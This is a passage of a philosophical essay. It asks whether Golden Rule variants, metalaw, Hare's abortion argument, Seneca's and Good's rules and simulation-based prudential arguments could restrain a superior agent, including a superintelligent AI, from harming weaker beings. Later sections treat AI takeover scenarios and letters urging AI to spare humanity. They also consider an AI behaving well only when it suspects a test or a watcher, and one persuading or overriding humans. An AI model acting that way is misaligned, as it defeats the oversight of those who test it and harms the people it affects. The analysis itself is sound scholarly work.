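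Freitas replaces Kant's test with the principle, drawn from physics, that living beings should reduce the disorder of the universe as much as they can. Beings that create more order, which Freitas calls more negentropic, have greater rights and deeper responsibilities. Under the resulting Rule of Submission, each race should submit willingly to the ordering acts of a more negentropic race, provided that the information gained exceeds the disorder suffered. This is a real example of a principle that the weak should yield. It can't be dismissed as a rule that only the strong would propose, because it singles out no particular race and Freitas, as a human, might have to submit.

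Freitas puts limits on submission. The duty to avoid harming others comes first, and every race is presumably entitled to the biosphere it occupies. But the underlying principle concerns the total order of the universe, and Freitas accepts that destroying order in one place may be ethical if the total increases. Flooding the valley might therefore be ethical if the agent used the power to build something complex enough. It is also unclear why anyone should accept the principle, since the fact that life creates order does not imply that living beings ought to create as much of it as possible.

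### When each party has to defer to the other

In *Metalaw*, Bohlander criticises the whole debate from the standpoint of international criminal law. One criticism is that Haley and Fasan both used Kant to support a revised Golden Rule without discussing why he might accept it, given that he had dismissed the traditional one in the *Groundwork*.

A more damaging objection is that when two parties want incompatible things and both follow Haley's Great Rule, each must give way to the other. If the agent wants to flood the valley and the inhabitants want to keep it, the agent must leave the valley dry, while the inhabitants must let the agent flood it. The ordinary Golden Rule can also leave two parties in disagreement, but the Great Rule does so whenever their wishes conflict, because it gives no way to compare those wishes.

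Bohlander doubts that Fasan's more specific rules help. Together, the right of self-defence and the priority of preserving a race might even justify exterminating another species. There is also no higher authority to settle disputes. Bohlander expects the parties to need a compromise, and thinks that a side with nothing to back up its position would have little chance of influencing it. This brings back the problem of mutual advantage, because the adults in the valley have nothing to back up their position.

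### Asking instead of imagining

In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, Cox (2015) considers how to make a superintelligent AI friendly to humans and arrives at a rule worded almost the same as Haley's. The Rainbow Rule, as Cox calls it, is to treat others as they would have us treat them. The reasons are partly practical. It is unclear what it would mean for a grandparent to treat a child as she would have the child treat her. She could try to imagine being the child, but people are often wrong about what someone very different from them wants, and the best way to find out is usually to ask.

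Unlike Haley, Cox treats the rule as a guideline for negotiation. Cox wants the parties to work out the answer together, whereas in most ethical theories one person applies a principle to the facts alone. People who talk often discover options that nobody had considered. For example, the philosopher Michael Sandel asked a class whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to give organs to four dying ones. A student suggested taking the organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway. Sandel said that this spoiled the point of his example, but Cox thinks teachers should encourage this kind of thinking.

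Negotiators try to identify the needs behind people's demands. The agent needs electricity and the inhabitants need their homes, so a smaller dam higher up the river might satisfy both. This improves on the deadlock that Bohlander describes, in which the parties hold to fixed and opposite demands. An agent that looked for such options would probably find many that the inhabitants could never have thought of.

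The outcome is less clear when there is no such option. Cox admits that an AI might negotiate as the Athenians did at Melos, and that agreements can harm people who took no part in making them. The guideline also needs careful handling when someone cannot negotiate, as with the valley's animals and youngest children. Even with the adults, the agent would be so much better at arguing that their consent might show only how persuasive it was. Cox expects negotiators to talk people into outcomes they did not want at first. That is often harmless between equals, but the agent might be able to talk the inhabitants into almost anything.

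Deferring to people's wishes can also harm them when the wishes rest on a mistake. Suppose a natural dam of rock holds back a lake above the valley. The inhabitants believe the dam is sound and ask the agent not to touch it, but the agent can see that it will burst in the spring. If the agent defers to them, they will drown. It should tell them first, but they may not be able to follow the evidence, and a warning from an agent that wants their valley will not seem very credible to them.

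One solution is to follow the wishes the less capable beings would have if they were fully informed, an idea Hare took from the philosopher Richard Brandt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this gives almost unlimited scope for paternalism, and that there may be no way to determine what someone would want if they knew everything. In the valley, it would also give the decision back to the agent, because only the agent could say what the inhabitants would want.

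A more modest approach relies on wishes that people actually have. Many people want others to ignore a wish of theirs if it depends on ignorance, except in matters they expect to decide for themselves. Before any emergency, the agent could ask the inhabitants whether they would want it to act on a danger they could not see. If they said yes, it could repair the dam despite their later objections and still be doing as they wished. If they said the lake was their own business, it would have to either let the dam burst or break the rule.

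## The Golden Rule applied to those who may become equals

The valley's children will one day be in the position the stronger agent is in now. If the agent was once a child itself, it has also been in their position, so it can draw on its own past as well as its imagination. R. M. Hare's argument about abortion uses the Golden Rule this way and connects it to future potential.

### Hare's argument from gladness

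Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, extends the rule from what we wish others to do to us to what we are glad they did:

1. We should do to others as we wish them to do to us.
2. It makes no moral difference whether the treatment lies in the future or the past, or whether we only wish for it or actually received it. So we should also do to others what we are glad others did to us.
3. We are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth.
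4. Most pregnancies, if nobody ends them, will lead to someone who is glad to be alive, as we are.
5. Therefore, other things being equal, we should not end such pregnancies.

The fourth step requires an account of which pregnancies are like the ones that produced us. Hare answers that the relevant features are whatever makes us glad we were born. People who are not glad still have a reason to accept the conclusion, because even they wish that nobody would have aborted them if they were going to be glad they were born.

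The argument does not assume that the fetus is already a person, because the one who is glad is an adult and the one who stands to lose is the adult the fetus would become. Hare thinks it is useless to ask whether the fetus is a person. If a law bans wheeled vehicles from a park, nobody can find out whether it covers roller skates by inspecting the skates. A judge has to decide, and needs reasons. Similarly, calling the fetus a person sums up a moral decision without giving a reason for it. Hare adds that if a fetus were certain to be miscarried anyway, little of the moral problem would remain.

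Hare applies the same reasoning to Tooley's kitten. If he discovered that he had grown from a kitten embryo that had received the drug, he would be just as glad that nobody had aborted the embryo. He would therefore spare any other embryo that had received the drug.

### Contraception and the next child

People are also glad that their parents conceived them, so Hare accepts a duty to have children on the same grounds as the duty not to abort them. He doesn't think it matters that the sperm and egg are still apart. If someone has a duty to open a door that needs two keys, it makes no difference that one key is in the lock and the other in a pocket.

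This extreme-sounding view weakens the case against abortion, because the duties can conflict. Suppose a couple will have only one more child. If they continue this pregnancy, they prevent the birth of the child they would have had later. To decide between the two, Hare asks what we would want if we had to live the lives of everyone affected, one after another in random order.

Hare puts the chance that a normal fetus becomes a living child at about 80 per cent. Suppose, using invented numbers for the rest, that either child's life would be worth 60 units to that child, and that the later child has a 50 per cent chance of being born if the couple ends this pregnancy. Continuing the pregnancy is then worth 0.8 × 60 = 48, and ending it is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, so the couple should continue. But if an illness during pregnancy means that the first child's life would be worth only 20, continuing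 is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, so they should end it. The interests of the mother and everyone else belong in the same sum. Hare concludes that there is a presumption against abortion, but good reasons can overturn it fairly easily.

The duty to have children has a limit for a similar reason, since at some point an additional person would burden others by more than that person gained. Hare also considers contraception less serious than abortion because a single act of sex is much less likely to lead to a child than an existing pregnancy is, a couple who do not conceive now may do so soon, and parents become attached to a child in the womb.

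### Gensler's appeal to consistency

Gensler (1986), in *A Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, objects that being glad of something does not make it a duty. Someone may be glad that their parents gave them hundreds of presents each Christmas. Perhaps it would be good to do the same for others, but nobody has to. Gensler relies instead on his consistency condition:

1. If you are consistent and think that abortion is normally permissible, you will consent to the idea of someone having aborted you in normal circumstances.
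2. You do not consent to that idea.
3. Therefore, if you are consistent, you will not think that abortion is normally permissible.

As with the child who runs after a ball, the test is your present attitude, not the one you would have had at the time. Gensler imagines a drug that does not harm a pregnant woman but blinds her child for life. Most people do not consent to the idea of their own mother having taken it at any stage of pregnancy. The argument does not assume that the fetus and the adult are the same individual, because you can ask instead about "the fetus that developed into my present self".

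Gensler then replaces the drug with one that kills. Most people object to the idea of being killed now, or of having been killed yesterday, at the age of five or at one day old. They could consistently make an exception for the months before birth, but Gensler finds this bizarre because in every case they would not be alive now. He accepts that the argument does not work against someone who really does not mind.

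He disagrees with Hare about contraception. At first he objects to the idea that his parents might not have conceived him. But he cannot want everyone to follow a rule against preventing conception, because the world would become overcrowded and people would starve. So he accepts, with some hesitation, that his parents could have conceived someone else a month later instead. A general rule against abortion would not have such bad results, so he sees no need to change his mind about abortion.

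### Whether permission requires consent

In *On a Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, Wilson (1988) denies the principle behind Gensler's first premise, that thinking an act permissible involves consenting to it. The example of the chess player's queen showed that people can do the first without the second. Wilson adds that if consent means only not thinking the act wrong, the principle is true by definition and gives no one a reason to change their mind.

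Hare (1990) considers a related answer in *Un enfoque kantiano sobre el aborto*, a later version of his argument. He imagines going back in time and telling his own mother that she would do nothing wrong by having an abortion, but asking her please not to. He admits that this possibility raises difficulties too large to deal with there, and sets it aside by supposing that he has to give her positive moral advice. The answer he sets aside seems to be the best way of resisting both arguments, because people can be very glad that someone spared them without thinking that the person had to.

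Wilson also asks which beings the principle covers. Someone who thinks it is all right to abort a mouse does not seem to be agreeing to their own abortion. If the principle covers only persons, Gensler has to show that a fetus is one. If it covers anything that will become a person, he is assuming what he wants to prove. Xu's *Reply to A Kantian Argument Against Abortion* makes a similar point about rocks, which people may throw although they would not consent to being thrown.

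Gensler has a fairly good reply, since "similar circumstances" include the other party's characteristics. I can consent to the idea of someone throwing me if I were a rock, because nothing would matter to me. The principle therefore doesn't need a list of the beings it covers, but anyone applying it must still judge which circumstances are similar, and people who disagree about abortion will probably disagree about that too.

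Wilson also objects to the second premise, because it makes no sense to consent to the past. Once someone has taken ten dollars from my pocket, it is too late for me to agree or refuse. This is true of permission, but people often approve of past acts or object to them, as a patient may on learning what a surgeon did while they were unconscious.

Wilson's objection about contraception is more serious. Gensler avoids implying a duty to conceive by appealing to the consequences of a general rule, so his argument does not rest on consistency alone. Wilson imagines a world without contraception in which every act of sex produces a child and people die if they abstain. A rule against abortion would overcrowd that world too. Gensler can reply that he is only discussing normal circumstances, but he has to admit that his conclusion depends on facts about those circumstances, facts that Hare's version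 included from the start.

### Whose gladness counts

Xu denies that anyone can judge a thing's potential to become a rational being. Silicon can become the hardware of an artificial intelligence, and a machine might one day turn rocks into intelligent robots without human help. This challenges Hare's fourth step, which treats some beginnings as relevantly like our own and others not. But people can tell that one outcome is much more likely than another without measuring potential exactly. Hare could also treat a rock that the machine had already started work on like the kitten embryo that had received the drug.

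Meyers (2005), in *Abortion, the Golden Rule, and the Indeterminacy of Potential Persons*, raises a different difficulty, which Xu retells. Charles is a philosopher whose biological mother gave him up for adoption. If she had kept him, he would have been "George", with the same genes but a different career and different friends. Charles is glad that she gave him up, which seems to make it wrong for a woman in her position to keep her child, but George would have been glad that she kept him, which seems to make adoption wrong too. The case challenges the assumption that there is one later person whose attitude determines which choice is right. Xu concludes that a fetus represents a set of possible people, so a rule about particular individuals does not apply to it.

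However, Charles and George disagree only about adoption. Both would be glad that their mother did not have an abortion, as would anyone else in the set who had a good life. Hare could also settle the question of adoption by asking which life would be better, taking everyone else into account. The case shows that we cannot use gladness to choose between two good futures, but we might still use it when the alternative is no future at all.

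Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why expecting to be glad of a choice can mislead us about whether to make it. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will love her child and may reasonably be glad that she conceived. Yet she should have waited, and before she conceived she had no child to love. Harman uses cases like this to argue that we can't infer a reason to make a choice from the fact that we would reasonably prefer it afterwards. That inference is close to Hare's second step. Harman allows that later gladness is a useful guide when it indicates which choice would be best. So Hare needs to say that living is good for the person who lives, and that we can count this good before the person exists.

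Giubilini (2012), in *Abortion and the Argument from Potential*, argues that Hare's reasoning does not always work, drawing on two of the philosopher Derek Parfit's examples. A pregnant woman can take a treatment that prevents her child from having a disability. Another woman, who is not yet pregnant, can avoid a similar disability by waiting three months to conceive. Each woman will have a child whatever she chooses, though in the second example her choice determines which child. Giubilini thinks Hare's reasoning works in both examples. But abortion is a choice between one person and nobody. If there will be nobody, we have no one's situation to compare with our own, so Hare's fourth step fails.

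Hare replied to a more general version of this objection in 1975. Suppose people release so much radioactive material that the next generation is half the size it would have been. Hare thinks it would be strange to say that they treated the next generation badly, but that they would not have done so if they had made everyone sterile and there were no next generation. The 1990 version adds that the argument begins with a real person, the one advising his mother. This helps with the first judgement, but when Hare applies that judgement to somebody else's pregnancy, the person in question is again only potential.

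Giubilini's view also has difficulty with couples who will have another child only if they end the present pregnancy. Giubilini responds that the question about this fetus is still whether it may become a person, but that leaves out the fact that there will be one child either way, which makes the couple's choice like Parfit's second example. The disagreement is about whether preventing a good life harms anyone. The children in the valley already exist, so the agent can owe them something whichever side is right.

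### An agent that was once weak

Neither Hare nor Gensler writes about superior agents, so extending their arguments to one is a matter of analysis and not a view that either of them defends. Suppose that the agent began life with a child's abilities, among neighbours who were as strong as it is now. They could have destroyed it, but they let it grow up. Hare's argument then becomes:

1. The agent is glad that stronger beings let it grow.
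2. It should do to others what it is glad others did to it, if their situations are relevantly similar.
3. The valley's children will grow as it did if it leaves them alone, and will be glad of it.
4. Therefore, other things being equal, it should let them grow.

The argument does not require the children to be the agent's equals already, or ever to repay it. It also applies when the children will grow to match the agent and may one day compete with it. A purely self-interested agent might then have a reason to drown them while it still could, but the agent's own neighbours could have reasoned the same way about it, and it is glad they did not.

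The argument protects less than it may seem to, because it protects only the children's growth. If the agent moved them to another valley where they would grow up just as happily, they might well be glad of that too. Hare's method of living every life in turn would also allow the agent to drown these children and raise a much larger number of happier ones. The drowned children's fear and their parents' grief would count against this, but a large enough gain would outweigh them. Gensler's question gives the children more protection, because the agent would have to consent to the idea of its neighbours having drowned it to make room for happier children, and it probably would not.

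Also, only survivors can be glad of what was done. Suppose the neighbours had flooded another valley to power the agent's school. The agent might be glad of its education, but it doesn't follow that it should flood a valley for another child's sake. It would have to consider the people who drowned as well, and they can no longer object.

The adults cannot develop any further, so the agent cannot say that they are like its earlier self and will become like it. If only beings who can reach its level are relevantly similar to it, the argument does not cover them. But Hare's test is whether someone will be glad to be alive, and the adults will be. To exclude them, the agent would have to show that it is glad to be alive only because of its great powers, and not because of its friendships or the ordinary pleasures that the adults share. That would be hard to believe if it enjoyed such things before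 it grew strong.

Including the adults in this way makes their potential for greater ability irrelevant. The agent would be applying the ordinary Golden Rule to people with lives ahead of them. Its past might still help, because it could remember having abilities like theirs instead of imagining a much simpler mind. But its memories would be those of a child with a great future, which may be a poor guide to life as an adult who will never grow stronger.

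If someone had raised the agent from an animal to a person, it might be glad of that as well. Hare's rule would then give it some reason to raise the valley's mice, but the burdens that so many new persons would place on everyone else would limit that reason. Gensler could reply that nobody can want a rule requiring the agent to raise every mouse, so the agent can consent to the idea of having remained an animal itself. But that reply works only if room and resources are scarce, and they might not be for a sufficiently powerful agent.

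An agent that was never weak could still ask what it would wish if it had been, much as Hare asks people who are not glad to be alive what they would wish if they were glad. But this again relies on imagined role reversal and has all the same difficulties. If the agent did not care about its imaginary childhood, nothing in its real history would change its mind.

An artificial agent might fall between these cases. Its makers may have switched it on at full strength, so that it never had a childhood, but they could have cancelled the project. If it is glad that they did not, Hare's rule gives it some reason to let other unfinished minds be completed. That reason does not extend to its makers. If they were adults in the valley who had reached their limit, they would need some other claim on the agent, such as gratitude.

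## Treating inferiors as one would want superiors to treat oneself

Another version of the Golden Rule might cover an artificial agent's makers even if they are nothing like its past or future self. Under this version, the agent should treat less capable beings as it would want a far more capable being to treat it.

### A rule for slave owners

In *On Master and Slave*, the 47th of his letters to Lucilius, the Roman philosopher Seneca gives slave owners this rule: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* notes that the ordinary rule had a narrow social scope in the cultures it came from. Seneca's version is explicitly about people of unequal rank.

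Seneca gives several reasons for treating inferiors this way. A slave comes from the same stock as his master, and breathes, lives and dies as he does. Cruelty also makes enemies, whereas slaves who could talk freely with their masters used to be ready to die for them. Ranks can also change, and Seneca had seen a former slave, Callistus, shut his old master out of his house while other visitors went in. When an imagined reader objects that he has no master, Seneca answers that the reader is still young and may yet have one, as Croesus, the king of Lydia, did.

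The stronger agent does not come from the same stock as the valley's inhabitants and has no reason to fear them, though it might still meet something stronger than itself. Callistus's old master suffered because a slave he had sold rose in the world and remembered it. Croesus, however, lost his kingdom to a foreign conqueror, who had no obvious reason to care how Croesus had treated his slaves. The risk of being conquered might make a king think harder about what slavery is like, but Croesus's kindness to his slaves would not have made his captor treat him better.

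Seneca praises Lucilius for scolding his slaves instead of whipping them, and adds that only dumb animals need the whip, but he does not ask him to free anyone. *The Perversion of Nature in the Slavery of Seneca's 47th Letter* reads him as regarding slavery as an inherent part of human experience and of Roman society. He applies his rule only to how people use their rank. Taken literally, it seems to demand more, since hardly any master would want his betters to own him, however gently they treated him.

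### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

The early literature on superintelligent machines contains almost the same sentence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, attributes a "Meta-Golden Rule" to I. J. Good, the British mathematician who predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, paraphrases the rule as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He raises it after imagining a future in which minds about as capable as ours are components of much larger ones.

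Vinge attributes the rule to Good from memory. In a note, he says he clearly recalls hearing of it in the 1960s but cannot find the source, and he asks for help. He points instead to writings on metalaw, including Andrew Haley's, but Haley had a different rule, which was to treat others as they want to be treated. Good's 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* covers the intelligence explosion but does not contain the rule. *Technological Singularity*, a later version of Vinge's essay, omits the paragraph that introduces the rule. Good may well have proposed it, but the wording is Vinge's, and whatever argument Good had for it is missing.

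Good (1980), in *The Chief Entities*, a revision of a 1969 article, shows an interest in the situation the rule describes. Good imagines people finding elaborate machines living on the far side of the moon. If the machines stood in the way of colonisation, people would be tempted to destroy most of them. They would do so with a better conscience if they believed the machines felt nothing. Good also supposes that far superior beings, the Chief Entities, have been observing humanity and may be keeping it in a sort of galactic zoo. Together, these passages have humans deciding the fate of weaker beings while stronger ones watch. Good expects such decisions to depend more on fear of retaliation than on ethics until humanity reaches "cosmic maturity".

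Vinge calls the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and reports that most of his friends don't believe it because its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate. An agent's inferiors cannot repay its kindness and its superiors do not need to, which is the same problem that defeats justice as mutual advantage. A defender of the rule can argue that payoff is irrelevant, or try to find one.

### Consistency about rank

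The moral reading of the rule ignores payoffs. It is an argument about what the agent can consistently give as its reason:

1. The agent thinks it may flood the valley because it is far more intelligent and powerful than the inhabitants.
2. If that is a good enough reason, it is also a good enough reason for a being equally far above the agent to destroy the agent's home.
3. The agent does not accept that such a being may do this.
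4. Therefore the agent cannot consistently rely on its superiority as a reason.

This has an advantage over ordinary role reversal, which requires the agent to imagine having a much simpler mind. Here the agent keeps its own mind, memories and tastes, and imagines only that a more capable being exists. It can't reply that a life with such limited abilities hardly matters, because the life in question is its own. But like Hare's fanatic, an agent could still escape the argument by sincerely agreeing that more capable beings may displace it.

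A more likely answer is that the two gaps are different. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) considers the Gorgons, aliens whose intellect far exceeds ours. If the Gorgons had no morals, meeting them would be like meeting a hungry lion. But if they had moral principles, they might care less about our inferior intellect than about our being moral agents too, who understand rules such as the Golden Rule. Someone who takes this view can experiment on animals and still object to Gorgons experimenting on people. On this view, the agent in the valley would have to spare the human adults, but it could flood out the animals and still consistently object if a superior being did the same to it.

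Drawing this line is legitimate because it appeals to a feature other than rank. But the superior being might draw its own line at an ability the agent lacks. The agent would then want to object that losing its home is bad for it with or without that ability. The same objection could be made on the animals' behalf against the agent's line. So the moral reading requires the agent to justify its line by more than the fact that the agent itself is above it, but doesn't settle which beings have protection.

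### Successors, simulators and the cosmic host

Van Belle proposes that a being can benefit from treating its inferiors well. Under the principle of "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity, a being may hope its superiors will treat it roughly as it treats its own inferiors. Van Belle also calls this "strategic magnanimity", which makes the self-interest plainer. For a superintelligent AI, the superior would be the more capable AI that eventually succeeds it, and in a footnote, Van Belle extends the reasoning to that successor's own descendants. Van Belle has high confidence in the principle but describes all such confidence ratings as subjective and acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for them.

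The successor would presumably care how its predecessor had behaved because it expects a successor of its own. But this incentive lasts only as long as no AI knows that it is the last. The last AI would gain nothing by rewarding its predecessor. If the second-to-last AI foresaw this, it would gain nothing by being kind either, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier AI, back to the one that has to decide how to treat humans. Game theorists know this problem from repeated games in which the players know which round is the last.

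Even the most capable agent may be unable to tell whether it has superiors. Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever run simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. If simulated civilisations can run simulations too, there could be many levels, with each simulation controlled by the civilisation running it. Nobody could be sure of being at the basement level, which no one simulates, so everyone would have to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps by moral criteria. Bostrom concludes that even the civilisation at the basement may have a reason to behave ethically, because it can't know that it has no simulators.

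In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) extends the idea beyond simulators. The cosmic host is made up of the beings whose preferences or agreements prevail at the largest scale, which might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences or a god. Bostrom suggests that people may have "both moral and prudential reason" to create a superintelligence that respects the host's norms. Insisting that human norms prevail at any cost may be arrogant and unwise. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a response to the draft, objects that Bostrom needs better grounds for his assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and how alike their thinking would be.

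### When kindness pays

The prudential reading can be put as a calculation. Let c be what kindness costs the agent, such as the power it gives up by leaving the valley dry. Let p be the chance that a superior being exists and judges the agent, and g the value to the agent of good treatment by that being. Finally, r is how much kindness raises the chance of good treatment. If a kind agent would have a 70 per cent chance and an unkind one 50 per cent, r is 0.2. Kindness then pays, on average, when

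p × r × g > c.

The table shows some results when kindness costs 1 unit.

| p | r | g | p × r × g | Does kindness pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | It breaks even |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | 1,000 | −1 | No, and cruelty earns a reward |
| 0.000000001 | 0.1 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 100 | Yes |

In the first three rows, the agent has the same small chance of meeting a judge and the same large prize, so the result depends entirely on r. Seneca's story about Croesus leaves r at zero. r is also the hardest quantity to estimate, because it concerns the habits of beings nobody has met.

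The decision also depends on how much the agent would give up by sparing the valley. If the power from the valley were worth 5 units to the agent instead of 1, it would flood the valley even with r at 0.2. The formula does not include the number of inhabitants or how much they would suffer, so these affect the decision only as far as the judge cares about them.

### Being watched and being alike

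r could be above zero in two ways. In the first, the superior being finds out what happened in the valley and acts on it. It does not have to think like the agent, but it has to treat the kind better than the cruel. If it were kind to everybody, whatever they had done, the agent's own kindness would not earn it better treatment. This is awkward for the prudential reading, because a being that followed the Meta-Golden Rule might well be kind to everybody.

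In the second, the superior never hears of the valley. Suppose two copies of the same computer program are run in separate rooms on the same question. Each copy's answer shows what the other's will be, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the superior reasons about weaker beings much as the agent does, the agent's choice is a sign of what the superior will choose. Vinge seems to have something like this in mind when he writes that if we can follow the rule, that might indicate something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. A superior that is kind to everyone is no problem here, since the agent is not trying to earn a reward.

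Decision theorists dispute whether such a sign is a reason to act. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it counts the correlation. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. The agent's choice does not cause the superior's, so on that theory r is zero however alike the agent and its superior are.

Even on the evidential theory, r may be small, because the superior might differ from the agent as much as the agent differs from the inhabitants. Also, if the agent already knows how it is inclined to decide, it may learn little from deciding that way. Suppose sparing the valley would raise its estimate of the probability that superiors are kind from 50 to 55 per cent. Then r is 0.05, and in that row of the table kindness does not benefit the agent overall.

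### Letters to future superintelligences

*Message to any future AI* (Turchin, 2017) addresses this reasoning directly to AIs, because Turchin expects any AI that wants to improve itself to read what people have written about AI. It contains about 40 arguments for sparing humanity, most of them similar to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes it prudent to believe. One of the main points is that kindness would take few resources. An AI that controlled a galaxy could give humans the energy of 100,000 stars by using a millionth of its resources. In the terms used here, c is a millionth of everything the AI has. If g is all the rest, p × r only has to exceed one in a million. Turchin guesses that publishing the text improves humanity's chances of survival by about one percentage point.

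Turchin describes an earlier proposal by Rolf Nelson, who promised in 2007 that if people built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humans. A real hostile AI could not tell whether it was one of the simulations, so it would have a reason to leave people alone.

Nelson's plan addresses the uncertainty about what a judge would reward by announcing the rule in advance. According to Turchin, its weak point is that the hostile AI may not believe anyone will carry it out. The AI has grounds for doubt, since running the simulations would use resources after the danger had already passed. The plan also assumes that an AI cares what happens to it inside a simulation. If the agent in the valley cared only about generating real electricity, it could reason that flooding or sparing a simulated valley makes no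 difference to that goal, and so act as if the valley were real.

Chakrabarti (2025) updates a letter that James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote in 2023. The letter assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates us and asks it to spare humanity in its own interest. It offers several possible judges:

- The AI might be in a simulation that tests whether it can be trusted.
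- It might meet powerful aliens. They could have picked up decades of radio signals from Earth, so they would know if it had exterminated the people who sent them.
- It might be at risk from its own creations. Because no signal travels faster than light, an AI could not closely control distant agents it had made, and their goals might drift away from its own. By sparing its makers, it would help to establish a norm that protects it too.

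Chakrabarti also distinguishes between the two sources of r. Treating humans well may signal trustworthiness to aliens who see it. Even if nobody sees it, it may be evidence of how other powerful agents behave.

An AI could object that humans don't follow the Meta-Golden Rule themselves. They are the only known example of a species far more intelligent and powerful than the others around it, and they farm and experiment on many of those others, which is poor evidence that stronger beings are kind to weaker ones. The people who sent the letter admit this and give a reply they call inadequate: humanity is a work in progress, and many people oppose practices such as factory farming. The senders can't make promises for everyone else, but they do promise to be kind to any AI that they have power over and believe counts morally, which is the least the rule would require of them.

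### Doubts about the judge

Even if the agent searched the nearby stars and found no rivals, it could not rule out simulators, since a good simulation would look just like the real thing. Turchin suggests that an AI that accepts Bostrom's logic should put its chance of being in a simulation above 0.5, and perhaps above 0.99. Bostrom's argument alone does not support a figure as high as 0.99, because it leaves open that civilisations die out early or rarely run simulations. Simulators also might not judge anyone's conduct. Even at 0.99, if only one simulator in a thousand did, p would be about 0.001.

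If there are judges, they may reward something other than kindness. Van Belle imagines a scorecard on which a superintelligence rates humanity for helping to bring it about, and humanity's best mark is for financial investment. Van Belle is also highly confident that superior beings would put their own needs above ours, and that the worst of them might be more malicious than we can imagine. If the world is a simulation, whoever runs it has let plagues kill a great many children, which we would not expect of beings who value gentleness. The cosmic host might similarly prefer a superintelligence that flooded the valley and used the power for the host's purposes.

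The case for kindness can fail if some judges reward kindness and others reward ambition. Suppose 60 per cent reward kindness, so r is 0.2, and 40 per cent reward ambition, so r is −0.2. The average r is (0.6 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.04. With p at 0.01 and g at 1,000, the agent then gains 0.4 units from kindness but gives up 1.

The last row of the table has a different problem. The chance of a judge is one in a billion, but the prize is so large that the expected reward for kindness is a hundred times what the agent gives up. An agent that reasons this way can be manipulated by anyone who describes a big enough prize. A rival could tell it that some unseen being will reward it a trillion times over for drowning the inhabitants. Turchin considers two objections of this kind. One is that an AI could ignore very small probabilities. He replies that some of the relevant ones, such as the chance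 of being in a simulation, are not small. The other is that far-fetched reasons for killing humans may cancel out far-fetched reasons for sparing them. He replies that the two sides are not symmetrical. That may be true, but to show it he would need evidence about what superior beings prefer, and that evidence is lacking.

Even if this calculation leads the agent to spare the valley, it does so for the wrong kind of reason, like a nurse who is gentle only when an inspector might be on the ward. The inhabitants would be safe only until the agent found proof that nobody was watching, or until the price of power went up. On the moral reading, flooding the valley would wrong them whether or not anyone was watching, whereas on the prudential reading the agent's only mistake would be taking a bad risk.

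The agent's motive could also make the bet fail. People who test an AI in a simulation want to know how it would act outside one, so they learn little from an AI that behaves well because it suspects a test. A superior being that could read the agent's mind might see the calculation and give the agent no credit. The agent would then have a prudential reason to become one that spares the valley for the inhabitants' sake. Humans can't change what they care about just by deciding to, but Van Belle leaves open how far an artificial superintelligence could rewrite its own morality. If the agent could permanently change itself in this way, the inhabitants would stay safe even if it later learned that there had never been a judge.

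## Duties to the vulnerable and the limits of benevolent rule

An agent that spares the valley for the inhabitants' own sake does not need a judge watching it, but it still needs to explain why they have a claim on the agent. Several philosophers base that claim on the agent's power over them. On their accounts, the agent has a duty partly because the inhabitants are so helpless that they have nothing to bargain with.

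### Responsibility for those who depend on one's choices

In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin (1985) rejects the idea that people owe strangers only what is left after looking after family and friends. According to the commentary *The Vulnerability Principle*, the book's central idea is that moral agents have special responsibilities to protect others "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to their choices. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* identifies the main rival as the view that people take on special responsibilities voluntarily, as when they make a promise. Parents are a difficult case for that view, because a child needs feeding even if the couple did not mean to have one. According to *Parental Responsibility*, Goodin finds it implausible to model parents' duties on promises and contracts.

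The agent has promised the inhabitants nothing, but their homes depend entirely on what it decides. It also matters whether anyone else could help. A swimmer in trouble depends less on any one person at a crowded beach with a lifeguard than on a lone walker on an empty shore. The agent is in the walker's position, because no one else in the valley can help. Hume thought such an imbalance of power put the weaker party outside justice, but Goodin thinks it makes the stronger party's responsibility about as heavy as it can be. That responsibility extends to the animals too, provided they have interests.

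However, people are often vulnerable to choices that others are free to make. A baker may lose her living when a better baker opens across the street, and a rejected suitor may be miserable for years. Neither has a right to protection from the person who caused the loss. Goodin therefore needs a separate account of which interests deserve protection. The agent might say that wanting to stay in this particular valley is like wanting no competitors. The comparison is poor because people need homes much more than they need a monopoly, but the vulnerability principle alone doesn't show this.

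In *Universalism, Vulnerability, and Egalitarianism*, Lowry (2018) agrees that a theory of justice should begin with people as vulnerable and interdependent, but thinks this starting point alone supports only a duty to ensure that everyone has enough. Inadequate housing, for example, is an affront to someone's dignity, but merely having a smaller house than others is not. If Lowry is right, an agent bound only by this duty could move every family from a good house to an adequate one and keep the difference. Lowry therefore adds a second level of justice, at which unequal prospects need a justification on grounds of fairness.

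### Newborns and the people who care for them

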